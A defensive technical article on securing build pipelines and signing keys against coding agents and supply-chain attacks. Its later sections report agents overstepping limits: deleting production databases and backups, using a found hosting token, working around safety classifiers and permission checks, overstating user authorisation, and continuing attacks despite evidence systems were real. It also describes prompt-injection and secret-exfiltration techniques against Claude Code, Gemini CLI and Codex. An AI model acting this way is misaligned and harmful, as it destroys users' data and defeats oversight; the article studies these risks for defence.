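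The flaw exposed public repositories that ran the action with a fixed prompt, including Anthropic's `claude-code` repository and the action's own repository. A malicious change to the action's repository could have spread to the projects that use the action. The Hacker News reports that RyotaK demonstrated the attack only in test repositories, and found no public sign that anyone had used this route against a real target.

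According to PyPI's guidance, events started by outsiders generally cannot obtain an identity token, with `pull_request_target` as the exception. RyotaK's attack is another exception, since it began with an ordinary issue.

A second route did not need the faulty check. Anthropic's example triage workflow, which many projects copied, let any user start the agent and gave the agent a token that could edit issues. An attacker could get the agent to reveal that token, then wait for a trusted person to open an issue mentioning Claude. If the attacker edited the issue before Claude read it, a second, more powerful workflow would treat the attacker's text as the trusted person's. That workflow could request an identity token, so permission to edit issues could lead to control of the repository.

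RyotaK reported the faulty check on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Work on the related problems continued until April. The action now ignores issues and comments edited after the run started, removes sensitive variables from the commands Claude runs, and no longer posts a public summary by default. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total.

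RyotaK still advises against letting everyone start the agent, having reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

### Limiting what each job can release

npm's sample release workflow installs dependencies, builds the package, tests it and publishes it in a single job that can request an identity token throughout. It does turn off caching, with a comment never to use it in release builds, and that would have kept TanStack's poisoned files out. But a malicious dependency could still publish from this job. PyPI recommends a publishing job with only two steps, one to fetch the finished files from a separate build job and one to upload them.

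A project with a coding agent could extend PyPI's arrangement to three jobs, with the agent in its own workflow file.

| Job | What it runs | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Outsiders' text, project code and whatever commands the agent chooses | Model API key and a read-only repository token |
| Build and test | Merged code and its dependencies | Read-only repository token, plus a read-only registry token if some packages are private |
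| Publish | An upload tool that the maintainers have reviewed | Permission to request an identity token, in a protected environment |

An agent that posts comments needs permission to do so, but it rarely needs an identity token. Claude Code Action requests one by default only to get access to GitHub, and a project can give it the job's limited repository token instead.

At TanStack, separating the jobs would have kept the identity token out of the job that ran the tests. The tests failed, so a publishing job that depended on them would never have started. But malware that didn't break the tests could have altered the finished package, which the publishing job would then have released, so the package still has to be checked.

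Each purpose also needs its own credential. Since September 2026, a maintainer can set up separate trusted-publishing configurations for an npm package's nightly and production releases, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A release needs to match only one configuration, so a strict production configuration gives no protection if the nightly one can also publish directly.

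Old configurations are easy to forget. PyPI attaches them to projects rather than people, so when a maintainer leaves and is removed, the configurations they set up remain.

Requiring approval for the publishing job's environment also helps if a collaborator, or someone who has stolen a collaborator's account, rewrites the release workflow. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that TanStack planned to let only core maintainers change its workflow files, and that it had turned off its caches and pinned each outside action to an exact commit.

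Staged publishing delays approval until the finished package exists and a maintainer can download and inspect it. npm made this available to everyone in May 2026. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), trusted publishing requires the same second-factor approval as stage-only tokens. The pipeline's identity token cannot give that approval. Since September 3, new trusted-publishing configurations can only stage packages unless a maintainer also allows direct publishing. Configurations from before May 20 still publish directly, so the new default won't protect many established projects until somebody changes their settings.

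With staging only, TanStack's 84 malicious versions would have waited for a maintainer's approval. The maintainers might not have noticed them, because they had just merged two fixes and may well have been expecting a release. npm scans each package for malware before allowing approval, which helps somewhat. But npm is also introducing batch approval, which lets one authentication release one version each of up to 100 packages, so two approvals would have been enough to release everything the attacker uploaded.

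People who install packages can also add a delay. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has proposed routine updates only once a new version is at least three days old, but it still proposes security fixes immediately. Researchers reported the TanStack packages within about half an hour, so a project that relied on these updates would probably never have installed them. The delay would not stop malware that stayed hidden for more than three days.

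## Signing certificates

A leaked signing key is harder to deal with than a leaked publishing token. A registry can stop accepting the token without affecting the packages people already use. But if the issuer revokes a signing certificate, the developer's legitimate programs may no longer install or open, because they depend on the same certificate as the thief's programs.

### What a signature and a notarization prove

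To sign a program, the developer's tools compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and sign that hash with a private key. The accompanying certificate, from an issuer the operating system trusts, contains the matching public key and the developer's name. A user's computer can then recompute the hash and check the signature.

According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, a valid signature proves that nobody has tampered with the software since the developer built and signed it. It doesn't prove that the software was harmless when it was signed. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and software makers, sets rules for public code-signing certificates. Its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) state that such a certificate identifies only the publisher, not a particular program.

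For Mac apps distributed outside the App Store, Apple also checks the program itself. The developer signs the app with a Developer ID certificate from Apple and submits it for notarization. Apple scans the app for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket. Developers usually attach the ticket to the app so that a Mac can check it offline. By default, macOS blocks these apps if they are missing the signature or the notarization.

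Notarization also lets Apple act against a single app. Previously, malware signed with a genuine certificate could reach many users before anyone identified it, and Macs stored earlier approvals, which delayed revocation further. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why notarize apps?* (2024) explains that Apple now has a copy of every notarized app and a database of their hashes. If an app later proves malicious, Apple can issue a revocation ticket. Macs check for these tickets much more often than for other malware updates, according to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*. But the initial scan can miss new malware and ordinary fraud, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* includes an April 2026 warning that fraudulent apps are "commonly notarised".

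### Why revocation also hurts the developer

Most Apple signing credentials are easy to replace, but in *The Care and Feeding of Developer ID*, Apple support engineer Quinn calls Developer ID identities "precious" because anyone who has one can sign code as that developer. Quinn advises most developers to create only one. A developer can export the identity, including its private key, as a password-protected file and copy it to a pipeline. The pipeline must also have the password to use the key.

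People can still install and run an app after its Developer ID certificate expires, but they can no longer install it if Apple revokes the certificate, according to Apple's *Certificates*. Revocation sometimes also stops apps from launching. *Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps* reproduces a Mac developer's account of this happening to his legitimate apps in August 2020, after someone, evidently Apple, revoked his certificates. Users saw a warning that the app would damage their computer. A team whose key leaks therefore has to sign new versions and get people to install them, preferably before the revocation takes effect.

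The CA/Browser Forum requires public issuers, which supply certificates for Windows programs, to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has compromised its key. Issuers can backdate the revocation to spare older releases, because Windows generally still accepts a program with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation date. This works well only if the team knows when the key was compromised. An issuer that knows a company has suffered two such compromises must not give it another certificate unless the supplier of the software that relies on these certificates, such as Microsoft, expressly allows it.

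### A malicious package in OpenAI's signing workflow

OpenAI replaced its Mac signing certificate twice in the spring of 2026, both times after an attack that began with malicious npm packages. AI agents did not cause either attack.

The first attackers used a fake web conference to deceive the lead maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests, CPO Magazine reports. They took over the maintainer's npm account and published two versions containing a backdoor. The Hacker News reports that Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

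On March 31, a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, the Codex app, the Codex command-line program and the Atlas browser. OpenAI judged in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers had probably not stolen the certificate. It based this on when the malicious code ran, when the certificate was loaded into the job, the order of the job's steps, and other factors it did not name.

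This reasoning is plausible, because code that finished before the certificate arrived could not have copied it. But a program left running in the background might still have reached it, as it might any secret meant for a later step. OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it.

OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow, which referred to an action by a movable version tag instead of an exact commit and set no minimum age for new packages. The malicious Axios versions were online for about three hours, so even a one-day minimum would have kept them out. These mistakes let the malicious code in, but it threatened the certificate only because the same workflow installed packages and handled signing.

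### Signing certificates stored with source code

In May, malware that attackers had published through TanStack's own release workflow ran on two OpenAI employees' computers. The attackers used the employees' access to enter some of OpenAI's internal source repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers took "limited credential material" and no code. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's products, and the company listed its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android signing keys as affected. It did not say whether the stolen material included any of those keys. It found no malware signed in its name, but replaced the certificates for all four platforms.

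After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum package age and checks on where new packages came from, but the two computers did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the malicious package.

Only Mac users had to act, by May 8 after the first incident and by June 12 after the second. After those dates, older versions of the Mac apps would lose support and might stop working. On iOS, revoking a distribution certificate does not affect apps already in Apple's App Store.

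OpenAI gave Mac users about a month each time before revoking the old certificate, because immediate revocation could have blocked new downloads and first launches of its genuine apps. It considered the delay safe because it had arranged for Apple to refuse to notarize anything new signed with that certificate. macOS would therefore block a thief's new app by default, though a user could override the warning. Cancelling OpenAI's own notarization credentials would not have been enough, since Apple lets anyone in the distribution chain submit an app for notarization. OpenAI also reviewed past notarizations for any it did not recognise, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

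### When and where an agent could read the key

If a job loads a signing certificate before installing dependencies, every installation script can read it, and so can a coding agent if one runs in that job. A key stored with the source code is exposed more widely, because any job that checks out the repository receives the key file, even if the workflow refers to no secrets and the repository token is read-only. GitHub's rules about which events receive secrets don't protect the key, because GitHub treats it as an ordinary file. An agent that only reviews code would have the key, as would every developer's laptop with a copy of the repository. Deleting the file in a later commit does not remove it from the repository's history. A password on the file helps only if it is stored where an attacker can't reach it.

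### A separate job for signing

The simplest way to protect a signing certificate is to build the program in one job and sign it in another, a separation that also protects a publishing token. The signing job downloads the finished program, signs it and submits it for notarization, without installing packages or running the project's code. Splitting the jobs may take some work, because many tools for packaging desktop programs sign them as part of the build.

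If the signing job loads the key from a file, anything that compromises that job can copy it. The job should therefore use few third-party actions, each pinned to an exact commit.

### Keys held in hardware or a cloud service

A hardware security module stores a key and signs with it internally, so the computer that requests a signature never receives the key. Since June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required certified hardware of this kind for the keys of publicly trusted code-signing certificates. The current version of the rules, dated June 2026, keeps this requirement. A developer can own the device, rent a key in a cloud provider's hardware or use a signing service.

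It is unclear how this fits with OpenAI's statement that its repositories included Windows signing certificates. A certificate may have predated the rule, or the repositories may have contained a login for a remote signing service instead of the key.

Certificates now expire sooner as well. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which Microsoft proposed, cut the maximum validity from 39 months to 460 days for certificates issued from March 1, 2026, though a thief could still do a great deal of harm in that time.

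Apple issues Developer ID certificates outside this system, and developers can still keep the keys in ordinary files. Quinn describes a hardware token as "a bit tricky" to set up but worthwhile for security. Apple's Xcode development tools also support cloud signing, which keeps the signing identity with Apple.

A hardware module protects a private key only while the key stays inside it. In November 2026, the certificate authority eMudhra revoked eight more issuing authorities that it had previously declared unaffected by a key compromise. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that a Python script had exposed private keys in a computer's memory during a transfer involving a hardware module. The exposure came from the company's own script, not from an AI agent.

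Microsoft's Artifact Signing, formerly called Trusted Signing, keeps the signing key in the cloud and uses short-lived certificates. According to Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management*, the service renews each certificate daily, and each is valid for 72 hours. If someone misuses the service, Microsoft can revoke a single day's signatures without affecting the developer's other releases, which greatly reduces the harm to legitimate users.

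### Keyless signing

Keyless signing still uses a key, but only once. Sigstore, the public service behind npm's provenance attestations, works in four steps:

1. The signing tool creates a new pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public one, along with the job's identity token.
2. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. Sigstore's *Fulcio* gives its lifetime as ten minutes.
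3. The tool signs the file and discards the private key.
4. The tool records the signature in a public log. Anyone who later checks the file can confirm that the signature dates from the time when the certificate was valid.

With Sigstore's short-lived certificates, the team has no lasting key to store or replace. But Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid identity token as sufficient proof of identity, so malicious code that obtains the token can sign as the job, as it did at TanStack. Anyone monitoring the public log may notice this afterwards. The short certificate lifetime also depends on correct software. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes a Sigstore flaw the company discovered that could turn one stolen identity token into permanent signing access.

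Keyless signing suits packages and server software whose users check Sigstore signatures. It cannot replace a Developer ID for a Mac app, because macOS recognises only developer certificates issued by Apple, as *Mac Code Signing at 20* points out.

The current version of SLSA, 1.2, still requires a Build Level 3 platform to prevent builds from accessing the key it uses to sign provenance attestations. This rule does not cover the project's own code-signing certificate. Level 3 also does not require the platform to prevent risky builds, so a project could meet it and still load a Developer ID key into the job that installs its dependencies.

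| Arrangement | What it prevents malicious code in the build job from doing | What that code could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signing job, with the key in a file | Reading the key | Alter the program before signing |
| Hardware or cloud key that the build job can use | Copying the key | Request signatures for as long as it has access |
| Keyless signing in the build job | Stealing a lasting key | Use the identity token to sign as the job |
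| Separate signing job with a hardware or cloud key | Copying the key or requesting signatures | Alter the program before signing |

### Checking what the key signs

All four arrangements can produce a valid signature on a malicious program. The CA/Browser Forum requires signing services to use multi-factor authentication or server-to-server authentication. Server-to-server authentication lets a pipeline request a signature with nobody present, and an attacker who controls the authorised job can request one too.

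A group called BO Team compromised a Russian software developer's pipeline and code-signing servers. The group got in through Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, not through an AI agent. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) reports no confirmed malicious release. But an attacker who controls a signing server may be able to sign software without copying the key.

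Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that used Artifact Signing to obtain fraudulent short-lived certificates without needing to break into a developer's systems. The group then sold malware signing to other criminals, including ransomware distributors. It set up hundreds of Azure accounts and created more than a thousand certificates, which Microsoft revoked. The fraud did not depend on a coding agent. The certificates' short lifetimes did little to stop the group because it could keep obtaining new ones.

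A signing service should check each file before signing it. Some services can't inspect the file because they receive only its hash. Microsoft, for example, advertises "digest signing", in which the developer's files never leave the developer's systems. Such a service could still compare the hash with a trusted record of what the release build produced, and refuse to sign anything that came from another workflow or a failed run. SignPath's *SLSA attestations* describes a commercial service that gathers and verifies such information from the pipeline.

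Each file also needs approval before release. If a coding agent wrote the change, a person should approve the release from an account the agent cannot use, and the approval should cover the file's exact hash so that nobody can swap the file afterwards. Even a careful approver may miss malicious code in a compiled program, so the signing service's log provides a further check. The CA/Browser Forum requires developers who rent a cloud key to log every use of it, and a team that compares this log with its list of releases can find signatures it did not intend to make.

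## Runtime credentials and agents that exceed their task

Runtime credentials, such as database passwords and cloud roles, are harder to keep away from an agent than signing keys are. A team can move a signing key into a job where no agent runs, but much of the work teams give to agents requires access to a live system. Even without an attacker, an agent holding one of these credentials can do serious damage by going beyond its instructions to finish a task.

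### Why pipelines hold runtime credentials

Integration tests check that a program works with the systems around it. They need a database and often a key for an outside service, such as a payment processor. A job can create a temporary database for its tests, but some teams use a shared one because it already contains realistic data.

A data migration changes a database's structure or records to suit a new version of the program. Pipelines often run migrations just before a deployment, and to do so they need a password for the production database. The deployment may also need a cloud role that can create, replace and delete servers. Many teams describe their servers and databases in text files, and a tool such as Terraform changes the cloud account to match. If someone removes a database from those files, Terraform normally tries to delete the real one.

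An identity token can replace a stored cloud key, but the session it opens has whatever powers the role has.

### An agent repairs a failed migration

Suppose an online shop's developers write a migration that stops two customer accounts from sharing an email address. It passes every test but fails in production because a few hundred old accounts have duplicate addresses. The pipeline starts an agent with the error message, the failed job's credentials and an instruction to make the job pass.

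The agent could stop and ask which account in each pair to keep, as a careful engineer would, but deleting the duplicates would also make the job pass. If the database removes a customer's orders along with the account, the shop would lose part of its order history too. The agent could also delete every table and rebuild the database, which is a routine fix on a developer's test database. The database would accept these commands because the role has permission to run them.

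The team may not be able to solve this with a role that can change tables but not delete them. In PostgreSQL, a role generally has to own a table to change its structure, and a table's owner can always delete it. The job that runs the migration therefore needs a credential that can delete tables, but the agent that repairs the migration does not.

| What the agent receives | What it can do about the fault | Worst accidental damage |
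|---|---|---|
| A role that owns the production tables, and a cloud role that can delete the database | Change live data until the migration succeeds | Loss of all customer data, and of any backups the cloud role can delete |
| A read-only role in production | Find the duplicates and propose a corrected migration, without running it | Customers' details copied into a log or pull request, or a heavy query that slows the shop |
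| A throwaway database | Run the migration as often as necessary | Loss of the copy, and exposure of any real customer data in it |

The throwaway database is the safest of the three, but it may not reproduce the fault. If the developers filled it with invented customers, it may have no duplicate addresses, which is probably why the tests passed. They could add some duplicates, or copy the production data and replace the personal details before the agent sees it. A person can then review the corrected migration, and a separate job without an agent can run it in production.

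### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. He wrote that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The agent was working in Replit's hosted development environment, where the development and live versions of the application used the same database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate the two.

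Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online-course community DataTalks.Club, published a similar account in early 2026. He was using Claude Code on his own computer to move a website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform. The computer lacked Terraform's record of what already existed, so Terraform created duplicates, and Grigorev asked the agent to clean them up. After he supplied the old record, the agent used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it, including the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent.

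In that case the user had given the agent the access it used. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, described an agent that found its own access. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test system when a credential didn't match. It looked for another and found a token for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway later recovered the data.

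The Replit case happened in a hosted development environment and the other two on developers' machines, not in CI/CD pipelines. They show what an agent can do with a live credential, but not how often agents in pipelines do it. A pipeline job on a fresh machine should hold fewer forgotten tokens than a laptop that someone has used for years. But nobody watches most pipeline jobs, so a mistake that unfolds slowly may finish before anyone stops it.

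Model developers can have the same problem. When someone at Anthropic asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, it ended every such job on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful.

### How often agents use access from outside their task

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Most teams would use the general-release version, Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger cybersecurity and biology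 safeguards.

The fall from 39% to about 3% suggests that training can greatly reduce this behavior. But a team cannot take 3.1% as the chance that an agent will misuse a credential in one of the team's jobs. The real rate could be lower, because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose and an ordinary task may give the agent no reason to look beyond it. It could also be higher in some pipelines, because a model in Anthropic's test had to leave the sandbox to find a credential, whereas an agent in a typical build job may find one in its own environment variables.

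Results also depend heavily on the scenario. In earlier tests, Anthropic gave models a security exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate Anthropic audit of Mythos 5.2's internal activity. Reviewers judged that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Some of the improvement in the sandbox test could therefore reflect better recognition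 of tests, but the audit does not show this.

Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers the company's own internal use. Anthropic's monitors detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started subagents (further agents that do part of its work) with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and all were attempts to finish the user's task.

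That rate is reassuringly low, but a long task can involve many completions. If each completion is one model response and a repair takes 200 of them, a rate of 0.01% could affect nearly 2% of repairs. The monitors may also have missed some cases, and Anthropic's staff may use agents differently from staff at other companies.

Training may have contributed to the problem. Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. Related cheating then appeared in exercises that Anthropic had kept out of training. The company removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

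### Agents that discount signs that a system is real

People often give an agent more freedom on a test system than on a live one. This works only if the agent can tell the two apart and acts on the difference. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines security tests in which the agent did not do so. In each test, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to attack a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

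Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first reported three of the cases in July. The company then thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on these statements. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

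To test this, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the run, without the task that led to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task.

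Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An agent repairing a test in a build pipeline might similarly assume that it may change any database the job can reach. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so it is worth telling an agent which systems it may change.

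A model can exceed its task even without a configuration mistake. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. This view is reasonable for the more extreme actions, such as uploading malware, but less reassuring about the underlying habit of interpreting ambiguous evidence in whichever way lets the task continue, because a failing build can give an agent the same incentive. Putting the word "production" in a database's name is therefore a weak safeguard.

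### Keeping production out of an agent's reach

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Clear instructions can make a failure even less likely, but to limit the damage, a team has to restrict what the agent's credentials allow.

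Using separate cloud accounts for test and production gives the most protection. By default, a role in one account has no permissions in another, so even an agent with full control of the test account cannot delete the production database. The separation fails if someone copies a production password into the test settings or lets a test role switch to a production one. Blocking network connections from test machines to the production database gives some protection against these mistakes.

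An agent that needs production data, perhaps to diagnose a fault, should get a read-only role by default. The role should exclude tables with personal details or stored credentials, because an agent that can read a password may be able to log in with it. Teams should also check what a token can do instead of relying on its name. Crane's token would have been harmless if Railway had limited it to web addresses.

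Terraform can save a plan that lists everything it would create, change or destroy, so one job can preview changes to servers and databases and another can apply them. The agent edits the configuration files, a job with mostly read-only access produces the plan, and a person reads it before the second job runs. That job should apply the saved plan instead of calculating a new one, which might differ from what the person approved. Terraform's plans and state files can contain passwords in readable form, so the agent should not receive them automatically.

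Reviewing a single plan also takes less effort than approving each command. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt the more they saw. Reviewers could tire of plans too, so the pipeline should flag any plan that deletes a database, or refuse to apply it without a second approval. After his loss, Grigorev decided to review Terraform's plans himself.

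Deletion protection is a cloud setting that makes the provider refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It stops a hasty command, but a role that can change the database's settings can usually turn the protection off first. It also doesn't stop a command inside the database from deleting tables or rows. A team therefore still needs backups, kept in an account that neither the agent nor the deployment job can change. Grigorev and Crane both lost their automatic backups along with the data, and each recovered only with the hosting company's help. The team should also practise restoring a backup, since an untested one may not work.

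An agent can run up a large cloud bill without deleting anything, for example by starting larger and larger servers to get a slow test to pass. Budget alerts may come too late because cloud billing data can lag by hours. A quota on the number and size of machines takes effect immediately, and a time limit on the job stops an agent that keeps retrying. The model API key needs its own spending limit because the cloud account's quota does not cover it.

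## Separating the agent from secrets, the network and the power to act

An agent can't leak or misuse a credential it can't reach. In a pipeline, though, the agent usually needs a model key, some access to the repository and a way to deliver its results. Teams therefore put barriers around the agent inside its job, or move the more dangerous work into another job.

### Sandboxes and cleaned environments

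A sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions that let a program see only certain files, processes and network addresses. Unlike a warning in the prompt, a sandbox applies whatever the model decides to do. Isbarov and colleagues report that such restrictions hid a token variable from the agent and stopped it from sending data to an outside server, an attack that worked in a simulator.

A sandbox doesn't restrict code that runs outside it, as Microsoft's researchers showed with Claude Code's file-reading tool. It also can't stop an agent from leaving a malicious file in the project folder for an ordinary pipeline step to run later. The sandbox itself may also have a gap, such as the debugging channel that Worty and Madder used to reach the runner program's memory.

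A strict sandbox mainly causes problems for agents that build and test software, because it can block the Docker containers, local databases and downloads that tests may need. Each exception the team makes to get the tests working again adds another possible way out of the sandbox.

Removing credentials from the environment of the agent's commands takes little effort, and it stops a test that prints its environment variables from revealing the model key. But copies may remain in other processes and in login files, so the sandbox has to hide those too. A command that needs a credential, for example to download a private package, will fail until the workflow's author explicitly passes the credential to it.

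### Restricted tools

Most coding agents let the workflow's author list the tools they may use. An agent without a shell can't install a package or search another process's memory. In the GitInject tests, removing the shell commands stopped every attempted credential theft, but it also prevented one of five ordinary review tasks, which needed the shell.

Allowing a few harmless-looking shell commands gives less protection. The Google workflow in those tests permitted five commands for printing and searching text, and an injected instruction file still got the agent to reveal credentials. A command that displays files can display a file containing a token. Some agents also filter each command for dangerous patterns, but the filter's developers have to anticipate every way an ordinary program can be made to do something unexpected.

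A restricted agent can still give a misleading answer, and the project still pays for the model's time.

### Egress control

Egress control limits the network addresses that a job may contact. It removes the third element of Willison's lethal trifecta, the way to send information out, and it can apply to malicious packages as well as to the agent. On GitHub's hosted Linux machines, a program with `sudo` access could switch off a firewall running on the same machine, so the job's untrusted code must run without `sudo` or the control must run elsewhere.

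The main weakness is the list of permitted addresses. An agent that works on a GitHub repository often has to contact GitHub, and Guan's attack on Copilot sent credentials out through such a permitted connection.

Someone also has to compile the list and keep it up to date, because a build can fail when a dependency starts downloading from a new server. A reviewing agent is easier to restrict than one that repairs builds, because it may need to contact only the model's provider if an earlier step has fetched the code.

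### Credential proxies

A credential proxy holds a credential on the agent's behalf. The agent sends the proxy a request without the credential. The proxy checks the request against a set of rules, adds the credential if the rules allow it, forwards the request and returns the response. OpenAI's Codex action uses a proxy for the model key and removes the agent's `sudo` access, because an agent with `sudo` could read the key from the proxy's memory.

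This prevents a thief from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but a prompt-injected agent can still make any request the rules allow. A proxy that forwards any request to GitHub would give the agent full use of the token until the job ended, whereas one that allows only reading the current issue would give it very little. Such narrow rules take work to write, and the team also has to maintain the proxy.

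An attacker might also disable a model key without stealing it. Isbarov and colleagues suggest that someone could keep opening pull requests containing material the model's provider prohibits until the provider suspended the key, though they did not test this. Automatic reviews would then stop, and maintainers might mistake the failed runs for an ordinary fault. Using a separate key for each repository would at least confine the damage to one repository.

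### Approval before a run

A maintainer who refuses to approve an outsider's run prevents credential theft, misleading reviews and model charges, because the agent never starts. Isbarov and colleagues did not score this control in their tests because it makes an automatic service depend on a person inspecting the run first. Contributors have to wait, and the protection ends once the maintainer approves.

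GitHub's approval setting for outside contributors covers pull requests, so a project that wants an issue-sorting agent to wait for approval needs another control, such as a protected environment or a job that starts only when a trusted person applies a label. The approver should see the raw text, including hidden comments, and approve one specific commit so that the approval doesn't extend to later changes.

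People can rarely approve each command an agent runs in a pipeline, because nobody is watching. Even on their own computers, many developers let agents act without asking, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the security non-profit OWASP. The agent then has the developer's full permissions with very little supervision.

### How Novee got past three vendors' defences

Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, tested several of these barriers on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He presented his demonstration attacks in full at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Meged used each vendor's own repository with its default settings, so the vendors couldn't blame a user's configuration (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). A single untrusted issue could start an attack, according to Underhill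 (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action ran 23 checks on each command to detect injection. The checks treated one Git option as harmless text, but Git used it as the name of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, Meged extracted secrets using commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read data.

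His third attack used huggingface.co. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official entry for CVE-2026-54316, explains that Claude Code's web-fetching tool had approved the whole site in advance, so the agent could fetch any page there without a permission prompt, even if the workflow's author had restricted its tools. Hugging Face lets users publish files and counts their downloads. An attacker could therefore publish some files, have the agent fetch particular ones, and work out the secret from the download counts, without the agent uploading anything.

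Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.163. The entry covers only the last of Meged's three findings about Claude Code. It rates the flaw as medium severity (6.0 out of 10), and an assessment from June 2026 lists no known exploitation.

Witts reports that Meged got past Gemini CLI's cleaned environment by reading the parent process, as GitInject's researchers also did. Google's advisory, as the GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) reproduces it, describes two further problems:

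- When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it automatically trusted the project folder. A settings file in an outsider's pull request could therefore make it run code. Novee's own report, which The Hacker News (2026) quotes, adds that this happened before the agent's sandbox had started.
- In the mode that approves every tool call, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on shell commands. A workflow meant to allow one harmless command allowed all of them.

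Google fixed both in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub action. An unattended agent now loads a folder's settings only if a maintainer has marked the folder as trusted. If a workflow reads text from outsiders, Google tells maintainers to harden the workflow before marking the folder as trusted. A maintainer who just wants a broken workflow to run again could easily skip the hardening.

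Official severity scores for the Gemini flaws differ. GitHub's advisory covers both flaws and scores them 10 out of 10 under version 3 of CVSS, the usual scoring system. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the settings-file flaw at 7.8 under version 3 and 10 under version 4 in its copy of the CVE entry, *CVE-2026-12537* (2026).

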